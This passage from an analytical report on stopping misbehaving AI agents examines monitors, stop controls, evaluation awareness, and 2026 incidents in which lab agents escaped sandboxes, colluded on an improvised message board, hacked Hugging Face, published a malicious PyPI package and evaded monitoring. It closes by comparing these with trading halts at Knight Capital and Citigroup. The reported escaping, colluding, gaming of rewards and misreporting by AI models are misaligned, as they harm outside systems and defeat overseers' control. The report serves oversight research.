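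AIR is also limited by its speed. Checking and repairing took an average of about 17 seconds for the coding agent, 31 in the simulated home and 38 in the browser. The checks also made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer. AIR looks for incidents only after a step is complete, so it would detect a wrong payment only after the agent had sent it. The blocking rule would stop the next such payment, but a payments department would still need a separate check to stop the first.

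AIR also relies on the agent to judge and repair its own mistakes. This is reasonable for accidents, and the test consisted of accidents and risky instructions that the agent followed. But it protects poorly against an agent that works around its limits, because the same model decides whether an incident has occurred. Xiao and colleagues suggest passing uncertain cases to a person or a second checker. For the more serious responses, using the second checker in every case would be safer.

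### Whether the stop control works

An alarm is of little use if the control it triggers fails. Some models have interfered with shutdown in experiments, so the control must work without the agent's cooperation. Ordinary software faults can also cause the control to fail.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) examines the approval and cancellation controls in agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. One fault, which the paper calls a "sibling leak", can occur when a model requests an action that needs approval in the same turn as a harmless one. To see how often models do this, the researchers gave five models ten tasks each and ran every task 100 times. Half the tasks asked the model to look something up and then act on it. Each run ended as soon as the model requested the consequential action, which the software never carried out.

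The models combined the two kinds of request often enough for the fault to matter, and separate end-to-end runs produced the leak in working software. Users had also reported that cancellation failed in practice. The exact rates are weaker evidence about the models themselves. The paper warns that the connection may have affected results for models reached through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Following the test's design, a firm should try human approval with several actions requested at once before relying on it as a restriction, and should check what the agent's tools actually did after cancelling a run.

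### Monitors tested against known failures

OpenAI estimates in its technical report that current monitors would have given more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face breach. This estimate comes from replaying a single incident already known to be real, so it cannot show how often the monitors would raise false alarms in daily use. The result would be the same if they also paged staff about fifty harmless runs a day. The replay also cannot show what staff would have done with the warning. In June they let an evaluation continue after an alert. To measure how staff respond, OpenAI would have to send them realistic alerts without warning while they are on call, mix in false ones, and record how many runs they paused and how quickly.

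OpenAI's other result, the fall in out-of-scope attacks to less than 1% of the baseline, came from a new evaluation, not a replay. The company compared the light, general instructions it uses to test research models with the software and instructions of its coding product, Codex. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary and writes that the rate "can" fall this far. The figure is also relative to the baseline. If agents compromised outside systems in 20% of baseline runs, the new rate could still be just under 0.2%, or nearly 200 compromises in 100,000 runs, so large numbers of runs would still need an outer barrier.

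Codex also has a feature in which a second model reviews actions that need elevated permissions and blocks risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary tests on runs from the incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. That is probably enough if the first flag ends the run, since an intrusion takes many steps. But if a flag blocks only one action, the agent can continue and may succeed with an action the reviewer misses.

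Anthropic's classifier for cyber evaluations ends the task after it raises a flag. Anthropic's 31 August post announcing the classifier gives no rate for missed escapes or false alarms, so outsiders can judge its design but not how well it works. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), also from August, includes evaluations of its offline monitors, a different system that reviews internal use after the fact.

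Anthropic may be able to measure how many escapes the classifier misses by running it on a model that the company deliberately trained in 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside infrastructure and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training, and several of the company's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The result might overstate how well the classifier works, because a model trained to cheat may do so more openly than one that learned to cheat by accident.

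### How often escapes go undetected

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how often a monitor missed escapes by asking models to try to leave simulated sandboxes. The monitor could see the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). An unidentified newer model, code-named DERWENT, did so in 32%.

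These figures exclude refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the rate should be lower for customers. The monitor did much better against the most complicated escapes, catching nearly all of them. Closing the easy escape routes therefore makes escape harder and leaves mainly the kinds that a monitor detects.

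Letting the monitor read the agent's reasoning should help, but this may become less reliable as models need to write less of it down. AISI estimated that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. In the technical report on this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. OpenAI's estimate of a day's warning applies to the models involved in July, and the company would have to repeat the test for each new model.

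### Differences between models

The tests above measure how well an alarm or response works once an agent misbehaves. The rate of uninstructed misbehavior varies greatly with the model and the test.

AISI ran five models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five broke the rules in some runs. Some searched online for answers and others attacked systems outside the task. The measured rates of rule-breaking are lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed cases.

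Anthropic ran models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox and measured how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives rates of 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

| Tester | What counted as a failure | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
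|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Breaking the rules of a cyber task | Claude Mythos Preview, 7.8% | GPT-5.4, 14.1% |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Using credentials or files outside the sandbox | Claude Mythos 5.2, 3.1% | Claude Mythos 5, 39% |

Small gaps between models mean little. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by about four scenarios out of 1,800, which is well within chance. Large gaps matter when setting a trigger level because they change how often a flag is correct. If a monitor catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, then at the rates in Anthropic's test, about 74% of its flags on Mythos 5.2 would be correct, compared with about 98% on Mythos 5.

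The rates also suggest that reverting to an older version is not always safer. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 left the sandbox about 13 times as often as Mythos 5.2. An operator should therefore test an older model in its own set-up before making it the standby.

None of the tests predicts how often agents will fail at ordinary work, partly because some tasks encourage failure. Most of Anthropic's scenarios could be solved only by escaping. In OpenAI's cyber evaluation, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. During AISI's tests, one model tried to reach the institute's evaluation systems while working on a task that a configuration error had made impossible. Agents used by businesses also face impossible tasks, for instance when a supplier's website is down. A firm could include such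 cases in its tests to see whether the agent reports the problem or looks for a way around it.

Asking an agent about its behavior afterwards is a poor substitute for monitoring. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests, models described their rule-breaking as wrong less than half the time when asked. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and thinks training matters more. The results for Mythos 5.2 are consistent with this: it had the lowest rate of unprompted sandbox violations among the five Claude models, but was the best at escaping undetected when AISI asked it to try. Since the first result concerns conduct and the second capability, an operator might reasonably trust the model with routine work while still giving it a strong sandbox.

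### What test recognition does to a pass

Mythos 5.2's low rate in the weakened sandbox may also be because it suspected it was being tested. The model voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In AISI's testing, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

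Anthropic tried to measure how often the model acted on the suspicion that it was being tested, rather than just considering it, by examining its internal activity during automated behaviour audits. It judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. If suspicion made the model more careful, the tests understate how often it will fail in real use. If it made the model more reckless, because nothing in a simulation seems to matter, they may overstate it.

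A cautious operator would give full weight only to runs in which the model showed no suspicion of being tested. If an agent completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, the usual calculation puts its failure rate probably below 0.3%. But if it suspected a test in 96% of those runs, only 40 remain, and these are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 7%. This discount is severe, since many models may behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test, and the 40 remaining runs may not be typical. But without evidence that suspicion makes no difference, the operator cannot assume that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

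More realistic tests would reduce the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. Anthropic has begun to base some scenarios on real internal transcripts and realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company also concedes that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers can detect.

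A failure remains strong evidence even when the model suspects a test. After Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during an AISI evaluation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

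This affects the restart condition that requires an operator to replay the original incident to check the repairs. If the agent fails again, the operator should keep it stopped, whether or not it believed it was being tested. If the agent passes, it may have recognised the replay, so the operator should restart it with narrower permissions and widen them only as it builds a record in live use.

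## What happened when AI systems were stopped in 2026

Between June and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each stopped tests in which agents had attacked outside systems, and the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two commercial models. People had to respond to alarms they did not expect, usually without knowing how far the problem had spread, whereas researchers in a controlled test choose the failure and know roughly when it will come.

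In the three laboratory cases, the problem was how the AI systems behaved. The government acted on a report that users could get past a model's safeguards and use its hacking abilities, which is closer to a finding about what the model could do. OpenAI had three alarms in about three weeks and handled each differently, so the table lists them in separate rows.

| Case and signal | Who decided | Time to the stop | What stopped | Restart |
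|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government, 12 June: a reported way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards | Commerce Department | Hours after the order | Two models, for every customer | 1 July |
| OpenAI, 27 June: agents scanning the research network | On-call staff | No stop | Nothing | None needed |
| OpenAI, 5 July: a crashed internal service | Incident responders | About a day after the crash | The service and the cyber tests | 7 July |
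| OpenAI, 19 July: unusual use of credentials | Incident responders | 5 hours 34 minutes to the first stops | One evaluation, then a family of models | One workload at a time |
| Anthropic, 23 July: old transcripts showing internet access | The company | Same day, but months after the first break-in | All cyber tests, then higher-risk training | Mostly by 31 August |
| AISI, 28 July: data leaving through an anonymity network | AISI staff | Within an hour | Related tests and access to the most capable models | Not stated |

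### OpenAI lets a run continue

OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but since May some had left each other messages on its internal service for installing software. In late May, a team at the company noticed an agent doing this, and also noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about this message board or its significance.

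On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the installation service as a message board and as a route into other systems. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run "was not required", according to OpenAI's technical report.

The staff had confirmed that the alarm was real, so *p* in the stopping rule was close to 1. Ending a research run does little harm, so letting it continue made sense only if the possible loss was very small. The staff apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator rights over the service the day before.

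Stopping that one run would probably not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which came from experiments that OpenAI launched on 8 July. But it might have led staff to inspect the service properly eight days sooner.

### A repair that lasted less than two days

Heavy agent activity crashed the installation service late on 4 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day. This time responders found an administrator account that the agents had created and scripts that let them run commands. The responders took the service offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident.

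The rebuild closed the holes that staff knew about and deleted the message board as a side effect. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new service failed. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

Three failed attempts are weak evidence that a repair works. They are consistent with a success rate as high as 63% per attempt, calculated by the method used for clean test runs. OpenAI's report does not indicate whether anyone relied on these attempts.

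The larger weakness was that OpenAI treated the problem as a fault in one service. It put the same research model back on the same evaluation, including the tasks it had not solved. Some of the agents had trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet were available, and they looked for both again. A better restart condition would have covered the agents' behaviour as well as the software they had broken into.

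Two members of METR's staff and Redwood Research's chief scientist later examined more than a thousand transcripts of what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents joined the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

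Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack. It faded from 12 July, mainly because many runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The agents had also found little that helped with their tasks. A cap on how long each agent could run may therefore have limited the damage more than any alarm did, although OpenAI had not set it for that purpose.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

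Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, which did not yet suspect its own agents, contacted the company as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual use of credentials connected with the installation service. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime the agents did serious damage inside OpenAI:

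- By 14:43 they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert.
- At 15:59 they gained full control of one of the machines that ran the service.
- At 16:48 they created a new administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later.

OpenAI's later 30-minute rule would have required a pause before any of these steps if the alert had paged someone immediately and counted as one of the most severe. But the alert looked like an ordinary intrusion, and nobody yet had reason to connect it with Hugging Face. Responders need time to work out what to stop when they don't know which program is misbehaving.

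All three of OpenAI's alarms came at a weekend. This may have affected who was available, though OpenAI's account does not discuss staffing.

On 20 July OpenAI blocked all ExploitGym runs. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, and cut the test environment's outgoing connections. That day they also found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, which showed that the two incidents were connected. OpenAI announced that it was responsible on 21 July, 24 days after on-call staff had let the June run continue.

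### The copy that staff missed

OpenAI took longer to stop the model than to stop the evaluation. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down, and had locked the weights away. On 25 July, OpenAI ended all training and use of the model and any models derived from it. On 29 July, staff found and shut down another saved version from the same family that was still receiving a little traffic.

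This could happen because developers save many versions of a model during training, and researchers copy them and train new models from them. A search for activity can easily miss a version that few people use. To find every copy, a developer needs a record of where each version is stored and which models came from it. OpenAI has since moved the known copies into restricted storage and removed them from their original locations.

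The missed copy also matters for shutdown orders. The bill that followed in the US House would require a company to confirm that it had complied with an order. OpenAI had full control of its computers and every reason to be thorough, but the shutdown reported on 23 July was still incomplete six days later. To verify a company's confirmation, a government would need to check its records of copies as well as its running programs.

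What agents leave behind can cause as much trouble as copies of the model. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the installation service's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. AISI had a similar problem when one of its agents left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. Stopping an agent has to include removing this material, or the next agent can continue where the stopped one left off.

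### Anthropic looks through old transcripts

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July. That day staff found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and the company stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day they had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs, all break-ins from a vendor's misconfigured test environment. Neither Anthropic nor the vendor had known that the environment was connected to the internet, and the instructions told Claude that it was not.

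Anthropic stopped its tests quickly after seeing the transcripts, but the earliest of these incidents dated from April. The two affected organisations it could initially reach had not noticed anything. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. PyPI's automated security removed the package long before Anthropic knew about it.

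The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Before July, Anthropic had generally checked evaluations by reviewing a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample of 1,000 of these runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six.

The large review missed a batch of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, as SecurityWeek reports. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages, using Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked most suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

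In one of the first three incidents, a research model identified its target as real and stopped by itself. In July, Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging. When Anthropic later reran the model from different points in the transcript, the model continued the attack in most reruns, so the original stop may have been luck. In the January incident, the model broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task. Giving an agent a working way to abort its task takes little effort, and operators could test it before each run.

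Anthropic also found weaknesses in human review. In the spring, it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide every flagged case. Anthropic admits reviewers dismissed some valid flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training. It does not blame workload for these mistakes, but a growing queue would make them more likely. OpenAI's staff made a different error in June, when they believed the warning but underestimated its importance. Tighter rules for dismissing alerts would help prevent Anthropic's mistake more than OpenAI's.

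Anthropic's September assessment states that its live monitors, such as the new classifier that blocks attempted escapes, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, though the company tested them on incidents it already understood. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious package, because Claude had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to the same conclusion. Monitors should therefore give more weight to an agent's actions than to its explanations.

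### AISI stops within an hour

AISI responded fastest of the three laboratories. It was testing seven models in 122 runs to compare two simulated networks. The models had internet access, and some safety filters were switched off. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and discovered that it had proposed malicious code to a public software project.

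AISI's *Incident Report* states that staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models. At the time they knew of only one bad run. They later found nine more, so stopping only the first could have left others going. Nine of the ten bad runs used Claude Mythos 5, and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Mythos 5 was used in 43 of the 122 runs.

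AISI's decision to stop was probably easier than OpenAI's because the test was small, the malicious code was in plain view, and OpenAI had published an account of its own failure a week earlier. AISI staff also had little to lose by stopping.

But the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, so it took up to three days for anyone to notice. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It caught the activity because an agent happened to use Tor, and an agent using an ordinary connection might have continued for longer. A volunteer who maintained the targeted software project had already rejected the code. AISI says this kind of human vigilance prevented the worst outcomes, though narrowly in several cases.

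Detection was the slowest step at all three laboratories. OpenAI's agents had regained internet access 11 days before the alert of 19 July, and Anthropic learned of its January incident about seven months late. A faster kill switch would have made little difference to either break-in, but it would matter more once monitoring improves. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access in several. Even if the alarm had sounded at the start, a response as slow as the one on 19 July would have taken more than a third of that time.

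### Two models withdrawn from every customer

The June case affected ordinary users. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was a general release built on the more powerful Mythos 5, with safeguards that blocked most of its hacking abilities. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from both models. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

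The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it disabled both models for everyone that evening, including Americans, whom the order allowed to use them. The scope of the shutdown depended as much on Anthropic's controls as on the government's aim. OpenAI had a similar problem in July and is now developing tools that let responders halt evaluations by type of agent, workload or task.

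The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), press reports traced the order to a US company that had warned officials about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The jailbreak reportedly gave access to the model's ability to find unknown flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details and that the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found only a few minor flaws that were already known. It adds that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

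If Anthropic was right, withdrawing the models prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used a competitor's model instead. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem, but its comparison with GPT-5.5 was specific enough for the government to test. It also argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses of this kind, so a rule that any such weakness justifies a recall would halt nearly all new releases. That is a persuasive argument against a general rule, but not against recalling a model whose particular weakness gave access to serious attack methods.

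Politics made the order harder to judge. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw it as another punishment in the government's long dispute with Anthropic. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company resisted the Pentagon's contract terms. Other observers thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

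The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown, a law firm, finds some factual support for the concern about foreign military intelligence, but no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person. The department had previously held that using software remotely is not an export, and three of its published opinions with that interpretation were still on its website.

### What the stops cost

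Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the main fallback for Fable's customers was an older one, such as Claude Opus 4.8. A person using a chatbot could switch in moments, but a business that had built an agent around Fable would have had to test whether the older model did the same work acceptably, and it had no notice to do so. Anthropic mentioned "hundreds of millions of people" when describing the model's reach, but neither it nor the government has published an estimate of lost work. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

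OpenAI reports that its laboratory stops did not affect its products or customers' data. It paused internal use of its leading models on research computers wherever the models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

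OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. The evidence about Astra also prompted OpenAI to slow down, so the pause was not solely a response to the break-in.

When safety tests stop, developers learn less about the models they are preparing to release. While Anthropic's cyber evaluations were paused, neither its staff nor its outside partners could use them to look for dangerous abilities in new models. AISI, a public body whose job is to examine the most capable models, interrupted its own work when it disabled access to them. OpenAI reduced the disruption by moving safety and alignment work to its new, more secure computers first.

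A small, early stop can set training back by only a few days. In February 2026, Anthropic staff noticed that a version of Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards. They went back to a copy saved three days earlier, changed the training environments and resumed training from there.

### What allowed a restart

OpenAI's restart on 7 July depended mainly on fixing known flaws in one service. After 20 July, OpenAI reviewed workloads one by one and also checked their isolation, network access, instructions and monitoring. ExploitGym stayed disabled, and OpenAI did not automatically allow lower-risk cyber tests to resume. The later standard is much better because it doesn't depend on staff having found every flaw.

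Anthropic resumed its internal cyber tests after installing the classifier and moving the high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes. It paused higher-risk training for several weeks, and by 31 August most of its reinforcement learning was running again. Some environments still needed manual review or an updated classifier. Anthropic had modified the training classifier so that models would not learn to evade it, a problem that does not arise when a classifier is used only to monitor a finished model.

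Outside testers had to accept further conditions before resuming. They must check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. They must also state what the agent may and may not do. Anthropic recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access, because if that is false, the model can mistake real systems for simulated ones.

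These measures strengthen the barriers around the models, but the models themselves have improved less. When Anthropic recreated the malicious-package incident in simulation, Mythos 5 would take severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. An operator should not expect the newer models to stop themselves if the barriers fail again.

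AISI plans finer control of internet access, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. Its report does not specify which of these must be in place before the paused tests resume.

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The more powerful model therefore came back first, presumably because the government could limit who used it. Until then, the order had barred some of Anthropic's staff from the models, even though they might have helped repair the safeguards.

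On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July through the platforms it controls, as *Fable’s Return and Fallout* notes.

In return, Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and cooperate more closely with the government, MeriTalk reports. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that Anthropic was setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, and was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Lutnick described the aim as "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026).

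These commitments are reasonable, but they do not include a published test that the models had to pass. Anthropic thinks complete resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so the government could not have waited for that. A shared severity scale would at least let a developer argue about whether a particular jailbreak justifies a recall. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that in June the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at first. Restricting a model before its general release avoids suddenly taking away something customers already use.

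### How far the accounts can be trusted

Most of this evidence comes from the organisations that failed. Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues wide access to transcripts over six working days and did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their report. They say they disclosed in the report any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their review did not cover OpenAI's response, so the times of the alerts and stops, and the account of the June decision, rest on OpenAI's word.

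Anthropic's account changed as its investigation went on. In July it described three incidents and considered them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September it had described four and concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It now regrets relying on what Claude wrote to make strong claims about what Claude believed. The correction is to Anthropic's credit, but it is also a reason to treat first reports cautiously. Pinsent Masons mentions a suspicion that the incidents AISI reported were a publicity stunt to advertise powerful models, but AISI sells no models, and its report includes embarrassing details about its own monitoring.

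Four cases cannot show how often stops succeed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents, including some in which agents faked results or acted against users' intentions. Axios notes that Meta also reported a model breaking into real systems during testing. The best-documented cases are those that somebody noticed, investigated and chose to publish. A company that stopped an agent in time, or stopped one for no good reason, would have less to write about, so these cases cannot show how often stops are false alarms.

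The four accounts also provide almost no measure of *C*, the loss from a needless stop. In the laboratories, the stops mostly delayed research. The June order affected people at work, but nobody has published a count of what they lost, and businesses could at least move their Fable agents to an older model. None of the accounts describes an agent stopped partway through a trade or payment.

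## What trading halts and kill switches have done in markets

Stock and futures markets have the longest record of automatic stops in finance. US exchanges adopted their first market-wide halts in 1988, and regulators have since reconstructed several trading failures almost second by second. The programs in these cases are an imperfect guide to AI agents because they followed fixed rules and could not reason. But they traded faster than anyone could follow, and the people in charge had to stop them after money was already committed, which does not occur in the published AI cases of 2026.

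### Three places to stop a trade

A firm can block an order before sending it or cancel it while it waits at an exchange, and the exchange can halt trading for everyone.

The US Market Access Rule of 2010 requires brokers with a direct connection to an exchange to check orders before they leave the firm. Their controls must block orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The limits must cover each customer and the firm as a whole, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Some checks are hard blocks, which traders cannot override, and others are soft blocks, which they can dismiss.

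A kill switch cancels orders that have reached the exchange but have not yet traded. Article 12 of RTS 6, the EU's technical standard for firms that trade by algorithm, requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, so it can cancel one program's orders and leave the rest. The article does not cover completed trades, which stay on the firm's books.

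In the United States, a market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in shares and share options for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, trading ends for the day. The first two levels do not apply after 3:25 pm.

A pre-trade block needs only the details of the order, but a targeted kill switch is useful only once somebody knows which program has gone wrong. A circuit breaker reacts to prices, so nobody has to identify the faulty program first, but it also stops everyone who was trading normally.

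### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 the broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of US trading in listed shares. That summer it set out to install new code on the eight servers of its order router, the program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges, but a technician missed one server. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched the function on. The function had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped sending orders when the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the function.

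On 1 August the eighth server began sending orders continuously. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, meaning it did not own the shares and would have to buy them back. It lost more than $460 million.

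Between about 8:01 am and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the old function. These could have served as warnings, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to the flow of orders. The monitoring screen did not display it, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

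Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so its engineers searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then began running the old function as well, which increased the losses.

The engineers had in effect reverted to an older version, which is one of the milder responses open to the operator of an AI agent. They had reason to suspect the latest change, but the fault was in the older version. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the faulty orders whichever version was causing them. It would also have delayed some customers' orders, but the eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight knew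 how to build an automatic shutdown, because one of its trading groups already had one for certain strategies that passed their loss limits.

Even disconnecting promptly would have left Knight holding whatever it had traded by then. Its purchases and short sales were of similar value, which gave some protection against market-wide moves, but they were in different companies. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. The firm was probably buying at prices its own orders had pushed up and selling at prices they had pushed down.

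Knight had also missed an earlier chance to improve its controls. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not review its wider safeguards against bad orders. OpenAI's repair of a single service in July 2026 was similarly narrow. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

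### Citigroup's mistyped basket

Citigroup had many more controls than Knight. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at its London business meant to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of another trade. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value, which created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

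| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order-entry system rejected it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused it on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended it during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| It was still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| The market bought it | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

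The automatic limits stopped about 94% of the basket by value, but Citigroup sold 24 times what the trader had intended. A leading index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and its regulators fined it about £62 million in total.

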